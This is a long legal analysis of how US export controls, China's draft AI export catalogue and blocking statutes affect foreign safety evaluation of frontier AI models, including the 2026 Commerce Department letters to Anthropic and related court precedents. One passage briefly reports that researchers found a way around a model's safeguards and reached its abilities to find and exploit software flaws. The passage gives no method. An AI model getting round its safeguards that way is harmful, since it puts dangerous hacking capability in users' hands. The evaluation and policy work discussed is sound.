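The United States has two main sets of export rules. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, cover goods, software and technical information with both civilian and military uses. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, cover weapons and related technical data. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that the EAR make allowances for friendly countries,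 while the ITAR require permission for almost any transfer of controlled data to a foreigner.

Both sets of rules include a deemed export rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. If an American in a Manhattan office shows a Canadian colleague controlled information about a pathogen, the American has exported it to Canada.

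The same transfer can therefore be legal or illegal depending on who receives it. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, sending a technology to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, giving it to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export, and sending it to a Russian in Russia may be forbidden. Under these rules, sharing technology with a British tester who flies to San Francisco to work in a developer's office counts as exporting it to Britain.

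### The directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses such letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular product, without publishing a general rule. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the chipmaker Nvidia had received similar letters about sales to China.

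The letter covered Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, and Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards that was already on sale to the public. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's briefing, reports that Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The briefing also summarises press reports that another American company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Users could then reach the underlying hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

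Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It did not lift the requirement for Fable 5, even though Fable was the version with more safeguards. Four days later the department withdrew the controls on both models.

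Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide by 1 July, but Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that Mythos 5 was not. Anthropic was still working with the government on which other partners, including partners abroad, could have it. Although the legal control ended after 18 days, the government still had a say in who got Mythos 5.

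The shutdown also prompted Anthropic to change its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality. The company might then be able to obey a second order by cutting off only foreigners. American customers would keep their access and have less reason to complain, so such an order could last longer than 18 days.

### Foreign governments lost access too

The letter applied to foreign government testers as well as ordinary customers. Its terms covered any foreign person, and neither Mayer Brown nor Chatham House, a British think tank, describes an exception for governments. Chatham House says the clampdown on foreign access restricted safety institutes outside the United States. The partners that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June were all American.

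The EU had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos before Anthropic offered it in early June. Days later, the directive ended the offer. American officials may have given some allies private assurances, but these would have been of little use while Anthropic had the models switched off for everyone.

### Whether an API connection is an export

The Commerce Department relied on two legal grounds, both open to dispute. One is section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the department to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. For this purpose, American law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown's lawyers note that the letter did not identify any item that Mythos or Fable was needed to develop, produce or use.

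The department also cited section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. A model that writes working attack code would interest those services, so the worry had a factual basis. But a rule about a few countries' intelligence services is weak support for restricting every foreigner, and Mayer Brown calls that use of it unprecedented.

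The more important question for evaluators is whether letting someone query a model counts as an export at all. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that remote use of software was not an export as long as the provider did not transfer source code or technology. The program stays on the provider's computer while the customer uses it. Companies across the industry have relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June. The letter to Anthropic nevertheless treated API access as requiring a licence.

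The Remote Access Security Act, a bill then pending in Congress, would give BIS explicit power to regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have this power. This inference is fair but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write laws to confirm a power an agency already claims.

Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government in June after those staff lost access to Fable 5. It asked the court to cancel the directive, partly on the grounds that the department had exceeded the authority Congress gave it. The department then withdrew the directive. American courts generally avoid ruling on orders that are no longer in force, unless the government seems likely to repeat them, so the department's legal theory may well remain untested in court.

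HSF Kramer's lawyers conclude from the episode that cooperating with the government may get a company better results than suing it. Anthropic's quick recovery supports that conclusion. But a quiet settlement helps foreign evaluators less than it helps developers, because the evaluators still do not know whether the connection they depend on is legally an export.

### Test answers that need a licence of their own

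A model's answers can be exports even if access to the model is not. The advisory opinions cover only the use of software, and they assume that no controlled technology passes to the user. If a tester in London asks a model in Oregon how to produce a toxin and gets a correct and detailed method, technical information has travelled from the United States to Britain.

American export rules apply to information based on its subject, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it. Just Security reports that the Law Reform Institute, an American research group, tested public models from four leading US developers. An expert in arms export rules assessed whether their answers would probably count as controlled technical data. Every model produced such data for at least one category of weapon in response to straightforward questions, with no attempt to defeat its safeguards. The testers did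 not build anything to check whether the answers were right, so the experiment is better evidence of the legal risk than of the danger.

Evaluators face this problem more than ordinary users do, because they often test models with safeguards removed. Bloomfield et al. describe evaluations in which the model designs pathogen sequences, drafts laboratory protocols and discusses bioweapons at length. The prompts, answers and evaluators' notes can all contain controlled information, and each instance of sharing them with a foreigner may be a separate export.

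Export controls exclude published information, so an answer that repeats a textbook is probably not controlled. The exclusion may not cover an answer that combines scattered public facts into a new method. An answer also does not count as published just because the model is publicly available, since the model gave that answer to only one user. The answers that would most worry an evaluator are therefore the most likely to need a licence.

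How much this hinders a British evaluator depends on which rules apply. For example, the EAR control proprietary information about producing ricin or the Nipah virus, but they waive the licence requirement for many transfers of biological technology within the Australia Group. The group's 43 members, including Britain, try to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Another exception covers foreign government agencies that work with the United States or an ally on biodefence or counterproliferation.

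The ITAR are much stricter. They apply to biological agents designed or modified for military use, such as weaponised anthrax. Britain, Canada and Australia have some exemptions, but these do not cover controlled information about biological agents. A developer that wanted to discuss results containing such information with AISI would need authorisation from the State Department. That can take a month or more, far longer than AISI sometimes gets for a whole test.

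A multi-year authorisation allows repeated transfers to named foreign parties, so it would largely solve the timing problem for an institute that regularly tests one company's models. It would not help an evaluator that a developer hires at short notice. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation for safety testing, and Bloomfield's group proposes a licence exception.

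If an evaluation breaks export rules, the developer will probably be liable. According to Just Security, the company running a closed model is the exporter because it decides who gets access and what safeguards to apply. Civil penalties do not depend on intent, so the developer would not automatically be excused if an evaluator tricked the model into answering, which is part of an evaluator's job. The EAR also forbid American citizens, including those who work for foreign evaluators, to assist the development of biological weapons anywhere in the world. BIS had not confirmed that testing a model for this ability was allowed, though Bloomfield and his co-authors think it should be.

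People connected with the Law Reform Institute wrote both articles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent writers. Neither agency had issued guidance on model outputs at the time. Still, the articles' basic point follows from the regulations' definitions, and a cautious company lawyer would take it seriously. The writers also see a benefit, because a developer responsible for its model's outputs to foreigners has a good reason to test the model before release.

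### A request instead of an order

In September 2026 the US government blocked foreign testing through a request rather than a licence requirement. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI, Politico reported on 24 September. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. According to Stan, an American official justified the request partly on the grounds that "they're American companies" and described it as existing policy for every new frontier model.

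The companies did not have to agree. The executive order of 2 June, which set up government testing before release, made the testing voluntary and expressly created no licensing requirement. But Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. When it announced the model, Anthropic said that only some American organisations had access and that it was working with the government to add international partners as quickly as possible.

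Anthropic declined to explain itself to Politico, but it had a strong reason to cooperate after June, when it had to shut down two models worldwide at 90 minutes' notice. HSF Kramer's lawyers had already warned that the voluntary system came with a threat of sudden export controls for companies that stayed out. Anthropic may not want to test whether it can refuse the next request.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that developers could again give AISI models before release. The Straits Times carried the story from Reuters, which had received no immediate response from the administration or the two companies. The delay for Mythos 5.1 was probably longer than the 17 days between the two newspaper reports, because Anthropic was already withholding the model when Politico learned of the request.

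A request is easier to reverse than a regulation, which helped AISI in October, but it is also harder to challenge. Legion could take the June directive to court and argue about section 4817. AISI had no decision to appeal and no licence to apply for, so its only remedy was diplomacy.

### China's draft list

China controls technology exports through a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* explains that nobody may export a prohibited technology, and that exporting a restricted one requires approval from the Ministry of Commerce. Other technologies can be exported freely, but the exporter must register the contract. The definition of a technology export covers patent licensing, passing on trade secrets, providing technical services, and other transfers out of mainland China through trade, investment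 or cooperation.

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, a draft for public comment that proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI (商务部, 2026). The comment period ran until 15 November. The new prohibitions and licence requirements take effect only once the ministries formally revise the catalogue.

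The draft prohibits exports of large models trained on China's "core data", the data most sensitive to the state, and offered as a service. It restricts models trained on the broader category of "important data". These rules apply to models of any size, and outsiders may find it difficult to know whether a developer has used such data.

Other models fall under the restrictions because of their scale or ability. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article on the draft, lists three thresholds, any one of which is enough:

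- training that used at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- at least two trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up the weights;
- capabilities among the ten best in the world.

A model can cross the last of these thresholds without changing if its competitors fall behind. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. The draft controls don't cover it because its developer has already published the weights, and the draft excludes any technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. ERNIE 5.0, by contrast, has more than two trillion parameters and private weights, so it resembles the model in Case 3.

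The prohibited list includes AI-driven generation of malicious code, and the restricted list includes AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. A general-purpose model may be able to do both, but the entries may cover only specialised tools. If the ministry applied the entries to general-purpose models, those with the most worrying hacking abilities would be the hardest to send abroad for testing.

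In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview published by the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson explained how the controls would work. The main test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Letting foreigners use a restricted model through an API, an app or a website does not count as exporting it, and neither does putting a lightweight version on a user's own device. Installing the full model on servers abroad does count, but the developer can get an automatic licence if it uses its own cloud service there and the risk is relatively controllable.

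Automatic licences would also be available for releasing AI technology as open source, for joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards. The spokesperson said such exports could go ahead almost as soon as the company reported them. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get further help with exports needed for training, sharing technology and making rules together. The spokesperson did not mention safety evaluation as a separate category.

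Under these rules, a Chinese developer could get an automatic licence to publish its weights for the entire world, but would need an ordinary licence to send one confidential copy to a foreign safety institute. The ministry's stated aim of encouraging open source explains the automatic licence, but gives little reason to restrict a careful evaluator more than the general public.

### What China already requires

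One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with the ministry before it exports any technology on the draft list. The duty applies to exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. It covers the following situations:

- selling or otherwise transferring ownership of the technology abroad;
- licensing Chinese technology for use abroad;
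- a foreign party becoming the technology's owner or gaining control of that owner;
- any other case that the ministry specifies.

The company must name the recipient, the destination country, the technology, its intended use and the expected value of the deal. It must also judge for itself whether its technology is on the list. A developer that sent its weights to a foreign evaluator under a testing agreement would probably be licensing them for use abroad, so it would have to register first.

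Registration is a much lighter burden than a licence. According to 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing deals within days of the announcement. But those were commercial projects that the government wants to encourage, so they do not show how officials would react to a form naming a foreign government's safety institute as the recipient of secret weights.

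The same commentary argues that testing a model for dangers takes far less computing power than training one, so more research institutes and governments could do it. It offers this as an argument for open weights, but the same reasoning would apply equally to evaluating a closed model.

### The two systems compared

The American and Chinese systems differ most over API access. The Commerce Department has claimed the power to block it, while the Chinese ministry has publicly excluded it from its controls. On paper, a European institute has more legal certainty when it tests a Chinese model through an API than when it tests an American one, but this helps little if Chinese developers do not invite outsiders to test their models.

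China has also published its thresholds, so a developer can usually check whether its model is covered. In June the US Commerce Department named two models from one company but gave other developers no criteria for checking theirs. Mayer Brown suggests that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could instead publish a control based on technical criteria, using its existing temporary category for new technologies.

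| Kind of access | United States | China, if the draft takes effect unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Queries through a public API | No licence under the BIS opinions, but the June letter required one | Outside the controls |
| Queries with safeguards removed | The same, and some answers may need their own licence | Apparently outside the controls, as a form of API use |
| Fine-tuning, activations and gradients through an API | Unsettled | Unsettled; depends on whether restricted technology leaves China |
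| A copy of the weights | A 2025 rule on some weights is not enforced, but BIS can require a licence by letter | Prohibited or subject to a licence if the model is listed |
| Documents and remote interviews | Licence may be needed for controlled technology | Passing on trade secrets counts as a technology export |
| Work at the developer's offices | The deemed export rule applies to foreign visitors | Possibly outside the controls if nothing leaves China |

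The entries for activations and gradients are uncertain because neither government has explained whether partial views of a model count as technology. The evaluator's case is helped by the fact that the weights are not transferred. But activations reveal more about how a model works than its answers do, and an official who wanted to restrict them could argue that they convey technical secrets. China's data and secrecy laws may also apply to material that its export rules do not cover, particularly during a visit.

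As the table shows, the June letter has been withdrawn and the 2025 rule is not being enforced, so in Case 1 an American developer might not need a licence today to give the European Commission its weights. The conflict would probably begin when the Commerce Department sent a new letter, which it could do as soon as it learned of the Commission's order.

Case 2 involves no true conflict, because neither Britain nor the United States has given the developer a binding order. The developer could lawfully give AISI access, but it would be taking a commercial and political risk, because the US government could follow its request with an is-informed letter. The developer would also still have to follow the ordinary export rules. AISI's tests of hacking skills or general reasoning should raise few problems under the older BIS view. Its tests on military biological agents may need State Department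 authorisation, even if the White House approves of them. The developer should apply early for an authorisation that covers several years.

The outcome in Case 3 depends on why the model is on the Chinese list. If the developer trained it on core data, the developer cannot export the weights or apply for a licence to do so. If the model is listed only because it is very large or very capable, the developer can ask the ministry for a licence, or argue that the evaluation is joint research and qualifies for an automatic one. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, the developer only has to register.

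The evaluator could also ask for less access. Under the draft, export rules would not stop the developer from offering a helpful-only version through an API, which would be enough to answer many questions about dangerous capabilities. If the evaluator needs deeper access, the developer could run the model on its own cloud servers abroad under an automatic licence and let the evaluator work there. The developer would have to agree to either option, because the Chinese rules do not require it to let foreigners test its models.

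## Blocking statutes and how courts treat them

Many countries have a blocking statute, which forbids people to give information to foreign courts or authorities without approval. A developer can cite such a law, as well as export rules, when a foreign authority wants to see its model. Companies have invoked blocking statutes for decades, mostly in American lawsuits over bank records, emails and business documents, and judges have usually ordered them to produce the information anyway. A developer asked for its weights would have a better argument than most of those companies had, but it would still have to prove that its own country's law leaves it no choice.

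### How a blocking statute differs from other bans

Whether a blocking statute applies depends on who wants the information and why. A French manufacturer can email engineering drawings to a customer in Ohio but may commit a crime by sending the same drawings to a court in Ohio as evidence. An export control would normally treat both transfers alike, since the contents and destination are the same. A secrecy law would apply depending on what the drawings reveal, and a privacy law depending on whether they contain information about identifiable people.

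A single law can serve several of these purposes. China's data laws and the EU's privacy law each contain an article that works as a blocking statute, alongside many that do not. The distinction matters in US courts because the Supreme Court has told judges to defer more to a law that protects a particular kind of information, such as bank records, than to one that merely obstructs foreign evidence-gathering.

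### The French, European and Chinese laws

France passed its blocking statute, Law 68-678, in 1968 in response to American demands for evidence. It forbids French people and companies to disclose sensitive economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information to foreign authorities, or for use in foreign proceedings, except through treaty channels (Saffroy and Bastien, 2023, *French Blocking Statute, a revival*). French courts have enforced it only once, with a €10,000 fine, according to *Document production under the lens*, a briefing by the law firm Hausfeld.

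Companies were already supposed to report foreign requests to the French government, but they rarely did because there was no clear procedure. Debevoise's *French Blocking Statute* (2022), another law firm's briefing, explains that since April 2022 a company must report such a request "without delay" to SISSE, the government's economic security service. SISSE then gives an opinion on whether the law covers the information. A French developer such as Mistral would probably have to report a foreign regulator's order for its weights, which are sensitive technical information.

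The EU's equivalent is Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law. According to *Article 48 GDPR* (2025), by the privacy consultancy 2B Advice, a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data has legal effect in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The EU's privacy regulators published final guidelines on the article in June 2025. According to Hunton's *Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities*, the guidelines confirm that a foreign request is not itself a ground for a transfer but say that other grounds may be available. Article 48 would protect users' conversations with a chatbot, but it would cover model weights only if they contained personal data, for example because the model had memorised facts about people.

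China has broader rules. Article 36 of its Data Security Law forbids anyone to give data stored in mainland China to foreign "justice or law enforcement institutions" without official approval (translation from Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Holds that China's Data Privacy Law Does Not Bar U.S. Discovery*). The law defines data as any electronic or other record of information, so model weights qualify. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) sets a similar rule for personal information. China's state secrets law is a secrecy law rather than a blocking statute, because it forbids sending state secrets abroad without approval no matter who receives them.

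In April 2026 China's State Council added Decree 835, a regulation on countering improper foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction. Article 36 forbids a general type of disclosure, whereas the decree lets the Ministry of Justice forbid everyone to comply with a specific foreign measure. Mei (2026) explains how the decree works in *China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*. The ministry considers whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has a proper connection to the matter, and whether the measure harms China's interests or those of its citizens and companies. The government can fine anyone who complies or bar them from doing business with Chinese entities, and Chinese companies that lose money as a result can sue. A company bound by both the foreign measure and the ban can apply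 to the ministry for an exemption.

### What American courts do

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand a wide range of documents from the other through a process called discovery. Most other legal systems allow much less, and their governments have often resented American discovery. When a party says that foreign law forbids it to produce a document, the court asks whether producing the document would break that law. If it would, the court decides whether to order production anyway by considering comity, the practice of giving weight to another state's laws and interests without being bound by them.

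The US Supreme Court addressed this conflict in 1958 in *Société Internationale v. Rogers*. A Swiss company was suing to recover property that the United States had seized during the Second World War, and the trial judge ordered it to produce a Swiss bank's records. Swiss law made full compliance a crime. The company produced what it could, and the judge dismissed its case for failing to produce the rest. The Supreme Court reinstated the case, holding that "fear of criminal prosecution constitutes a weighty excuse for nonproduction", but it did not hold that the order itself was wrong. American judges have since used *Rogers* mainly to decide how harshly to punish a party that disobeys an order, and a company that has honestly tried to comply should receive a lighter punishment.

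The leading case on whether to order production despite a blocking statute is *Aérospatiale* (1987). People injured when a small plane crashed in Iowa sued its French manufacturers, which argued that French law allowed them to provide evidence only through the Hague Evidence Convention. Under this 1970 treaty, a court can ask a central authority in the other country to have the evidence gathered under that country's procedures, or it can appoint a commissioner to collect it. The United States had pushed for the treaty so that its litigants could get evidence abroad, but the Supreme Court treated it as optional and held that a blocking statute does not take away an American court's power to order production.

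The majority declined to set specific rules but listed five factors relevant to comity in a footnote, and lower courts turned those factors into a test. In *Court-Ordered Law Breaking*, Sant (2015) reviewed 56 decisions that had applied the factors where production would violate foreign law, and counted how often judges found that each factor favoured production.

- **Importance of the information to the case.** This favoured production in 49 of the 54 decisions that assessed it. Sant found that judges often settled for mere relevance.
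- **Specificity of the request.** This favoured production in 52 of 56 decisions, including one about hundreds of thousands of emails.
- **Whether the information originated in the United States.** This favoured production in only 6% of decisions, since the documents had usually originated abroad.
- **Availability of other ways to get the information.** This favoured production in at least 80% of decisions. One court rejected the Hague Convention because the process could take six weeks to begin.
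- **The national interests on each side.** This favoured production in 42 of 52 decisions. Courts usually call it the most important factor.

Sant, who had litigated this issue himself, concludes that American judges are biased towards American discovery, as four dissenting justices had predicted in *Aérospatiale*. His count is limited to findings on each factor rather than final orders, and it leaves out decisions that used a different test or gave little reasoning. The origin of the information, which he treats as a neutral control because it is a matter of fact, is a poor control because these disputes rarely arise unless the documents are abroad. Lawyers may also avoid fighting over requests they expect to lose.

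Some of the reasoning Sant quotes is hard to defend. Judges often rely on the American interest in "fully and fairly adjudicating matters" before American courts, but that interest exists in every lawsuit, so it cannot help a judge decide which foreign laws deserve respect. The problem is also no longer rare. Sant found two qualifying cases in the decade after *Aérospatiale* and 50 between 2005 and 2014.

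### Proving that the laws conflict

A company can lose before the court weighs any of these factors if it cannot show a true conflict. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), London insurers accused of conspiring to restrict insurance in the United States argued that their conduct was lawful in Britain. The Supreme Court found no conflict, because British law did not require what American law prohibited and the insurers could have obeyed both. By that standard, a home government's policy or preference is not enough. A developer that withheld a model merely because the White House had asked it to would fail to show a true conflict.

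Courts have also ordered companies to produce documents despite objections based on China's privacy law, PIPL. In *Owen v. Elastos Foundation* (2023), investors suing over a cryptocurrency sought documents that the defendants said PIPL protected, and the court granted the investors' motion to compel production. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* reports two federal decisions that PIPL did not bar discovery because it has an exception for transfers needed to fulfil statutory duties. Article 36 and the state secrets law have no similar exception, so objections based on them are harder to overcome.

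A government may tell the court that its law forbids disclosure, and the court must decide how much weight to give that claim. This question took well over a decade to resolve in the Vitamin C litigation. American buyers accused Chinese vitamin makers of fixing prices, and the makers replied that their government had required it. China's commerce ministry backed them, but this did not persuade the trial judge, partly because China had told the World Trade Organization that it no longer controlled vitamin C exports. An appeals court then held that judges had to accept the ministry's account if it was reasonable.

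In 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that American courts owe a foreign government's statement "respectful consideration" but may also look at how clear and well supported it is, why the government made it, and whether it fits the government's earlier statements. The appeals court checked the ministry's account in 2021, decided that Chinese law had required the price-fixing, and ordered the case dismissed on grounds of comity, as the ministry had wanted.

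This test might also cast doubt on the US Commerce Department's statements, because its June 2026 letter to Anthropic contradicted its published opinions on whether remote use of software is an export. A foreign court would have good reason to ask which position was correct before accepting that American law barred a developer from opening an API to evaluators.

### General objections and specific ones

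Rulings from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a government's objection carries more weight when it concerns particular documents. In *EPAC Tech. LTD v Interforum S.A* (2026), New York's Appellate Division, First Department, considered a dispute over printing services in France. The French defendants wanted all evidence-gathering to go through the Hague Convention. They relied on the 2022 reforms and on letters in which SISSE directed them to use the Convention.

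The court refused, holding that the reforms had clarified the procedure without substantially increasing the risk of prosecution, and that the letters did not identify a French interest in any specific kind of material. The defendants had also agreed by contract to settle disputes in New York. Only the origin of the information clearly favoured them. The High Court in London has taken a similar view of the French law. According to Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024), it ordered carmakers to disclose documents because it saw no real risk of prosecution in France even after the reforms.

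The Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi did better by taking its documents to the Chinese authorities one by one. In *In re Didi Global Inc. Securities Litigation* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, investors sought documents about the company. DiDi found more than 40,000 relevant documents and submitted them all for approval. After the authorities responded, it produced about 37,000 in full and 1,500 with redactions, and withheld about 2,100.

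In January 2025 Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered a DiDi witness to testify despite the company's objections under Chinese law. In March he declined, "at least yet", to order production of the remaining documents. He accepted that Chinese law prohibited their disclosure and that China had a legitimate interest in withholding them. Other defendants had already produced nearly all the redacted documents in full. But he ordered DiDi to describe the withheld documents properly, because it had labelled almost every one "government information", and he let the investors ask again for any that proved important. He approved a $740 million settlement of the case in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Didi’s $740 Million IPO Investor Settlement Gets Court Approval* (2026).

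Courts can reject a less specific official objection, even one from China. King & Wood Mallesons' *US federal court rules that PRC secrecy laws are insufficient basis* describes a case in which the defendants submitted a Chinese lawyer's declaration and a letter from a local commerce bureau to show that they might face sanctions under the Counterespionage Law. The court called the threat speculative and ordered production.

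### Should courts discount these laws?

The argument for ordering production despite a blocking statute depends on the statute's purpose. A foreign court has little reason to respect a law that exists mainly to frustrate foreign courts, but overriding one that protects bank customers or military secrets harms someone. The argument is fair when applied to the French statute, which covers almost any sensitive business information and lets companies send much of it abroad for other purposes. It is weak against rules that protect something specific, as export controls on model weights would.

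Supporters point out that governments rarely enforce blocking statutes. France has enforced its statute once in more than half a century, and Judge Kaplan noted that DiDi had suffered no apparent hardship for largely complying with his January order. A New York judge wrote in 2014 that a country that truly valued such a policy "will prosecute its citizens for so complying".

Sant replies that foreign governments often hold back out of mercy for companies caught between conflicting laws. American courts then treat this restraint as proof that the law is not serious, so a company has to be punished before it can show that the risk is real. In one case he describes, an American court fined a bank $10,000 a day for refusing to break Malaysian secrecy law, although the bank was not a party to the lawsuit. The fines continued until the bank paid the plaintiffs $250,000 to settle. The American Bar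 Association has objected that such orders undermine the rule of law because the company has to break either the foreign law or the order.

Fairness is the strongest part of the argument for ordering production despite a blocking statute, because injured people would otherwise be left without evidence. A company that profits from a market should answer to that market's courts, and if blocking statutes always worked, any country could exempt its companies from foreign lawsuits by passing one. Fairness does not require a court to order production at once, though. The court can first try the Hague Convention, ask the foreign government for permission, or narrow the request.

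The US government has asked American courts to show more restraint. In 2013 Jordan protested against a court order that punished Arab Bank for obeying Jordanian secrecy law. In a brief to the Supreme Court, the US government agreed that the lower courts had given "insufficient weight" to foreign governments' interest in enforcing their laws at home. An American developer resisting a European order for its weights could usefully cite that brief.

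On balance, courts are right to discount a blanket objection under a law that nobody enforces. They have much less reason to do so when a government has examined a particular item and refused to release it. But if courts give these specific refusals more weight, governments have an incentive to issue more of them, and China's 2026 decree gives its ministry an easy way to do that.

### The five factors and model weights

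Suppose an American company sues a Chinese developer for copying its model and demands the weights of the developer's model. The weights could be very important evidence, because they might contain traces of copying that don't appear in the model's answers. They would be less important if a user were suing over dangerous advice from a chatbot, since the user could ask the chatbot the same question again or read the logs.

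The request would be specific in that it names a single set of files, but Sant argues that the factor should measure how narrow a request is, and the weights contain everything the model has learned. If the developer trained the model in China, the third factor would favour the developer. The fourth often would too, because the plaintiff could query the model, run tests on the developer's servers or have an expert examine the weights there.

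The national interests would be more evenly balanced than in most of Sant's cases, because a government that restricts a model for security reasons has a more serious interest than one that simply dislikes American procedure. *Aérospatiale* also calls for more caution with intrusive requests, such as those for design specifications and engineering plans, and model weights are at least as sensitive. The factors don't account for how much more damage leaked weights could do than a leaked email.

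An American court might therefore start with tests on the developer's servers and order a copy only if those tests were inconclusive, but developers cannot rely on this. In *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd. et al*, the Chinese radio maker Hytera had applied to its government for a security assessment and permission to export particular code files. The court referred both sides to its earlier decision in another case, where it had ordered discovery to proceed despite any potential violation of Chinese law.

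### When a regulator asks

A safety regulator's demand differs from a discovery request in a lawsuit, where a private party wants information and a judge decides whether it can have it. In Case 1, the Commission both wants the weights and decides whether to order their release, and a court becomes involved only if the developer challenges the decision. According to Geoffrey Miller, a law professor at New York University whom Sant cites, regulators often demand information in violation of foreign law, but companies rarely litigate because the risk is too great.

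The Hague Convention covers only civil and commercial matters, so the EU and the United States would need another agreement to pass a safety regulator's request through official channels.

The closest European precedent concerns Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. In 2024 the Commission inspected its Dutch and Polish subsidiaries to find out whether foreign subsidies had given them an unfair advantage. It asked for employees' mailboxes, which were on the parent company's servers in China. Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for foreign subsidies* explains that a company that obstructs an inspection under the foreign subsidies rules risks a fine of up to 1% of annual turnover, plus daily penalties. The maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act is 3% of annual turnover.

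Nuctech refused and asked the EU's General Court to suspend the request, citing Article 36, PIPL and the state secrets law, according to A&O Shearman's *EU foreign subsidy regulation*. The court rejected the application in August 2024. According to Skadden, Nuctech had not established that producing the data would force it to break Chinese law. VBB's *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026) describes the General Court's hearing of the main case on 14 April 2026. The case was still pending in mid-2026.

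On 15 May the Chinese Ministry of Justice used its new decree to declare the Commission's investigative measures improper and forbid any organisation or individual to carry them out or assist with them. It did the same on 19 August for an investigation into the online retailer JD.com, which wanted to buy a German electronics chain. Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson's complaint that the EU had demanded extensive information from banks in China, some of it unrelated to the case. Nuctech could not prove in 2024 that Chinese law prevented it from complying, but it now has an official notice to that effect.

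A foreign blocking statute may still not excuse a company in the EU. American law recognises a limited defence of foreign compulsion, which can excuse a company for conduct that a foreign government forced on it. Mei, a postgraduate law student, argues that EU law has no such doctrine. He relies on the General Court's 2024 order, under which a company that chooses to do business in the EU cannot, in principle, use another country's law to escape mandatory EU rules. The order was interim, and the court could decide differently in its final judgment. The EU's position is also harder to defend because the EU has its own blocking statute, a 1996 regulation that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions.

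A general argument that export rules might apply is therefore unlikely to help the American developer in Case 1 much. If the Commerce Department refuses it a licence, the developer should get the refusal in writing. A written refusal would prove the conflict much better than Nuctech could in 2024. On the current reading of EU law, the refusal would not excuse the developer, but it could help reduce the fine.

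In Case 3, the outcome may depend on who the evaluator is. The AI Office can impose fines, so Chinese officials would probably treat it as a law enforcement institution under Article 36, and the developer would need approval to send it the weights. If the Office issued a formal order, the Ministry of Justice could also issue a notice against it. A notice could forbid the developer to cooperate with the evaluation even through an API, although China's proposed export controls would allow API access.

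AISI and private evaluators cannot compel anyone, so there is no foreign measure for the ministry to block, and Article 36 probably does not apply to them. A Chinese developer may find it legally safer to accept a voluntary test from AISI than to obey an EU order. It would still have to follow the export rules, and if the weights counted as a state secret, it would need approval to send them to either AISI or the EU.

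## The US–China dispute over audit inspections

If the European Commission demanded files that another country's law bars from leaving, it would be doing what American regulators did with China. For nearly twenty years, American inspectors asked to see the records of Chinese accounting firms, and the Chinese government refused. It relented in 2022, after Congress threatened to bar about 200 Chinese companies from American stock markets. A government that wants to examine foreign AI models might hope a similar threat would work.

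### What the inspectors wanted to see

A company that sells shares to the public has to publish its accounts, and an outside accounting firm, the auditor, checks them. The auditor might count the goods in a warehouse, trace a sample of sales back to the invoices, or ask a bank to confirm the company's balance. Its working papers record what it tested, what it found and why it accepted the company's figures.

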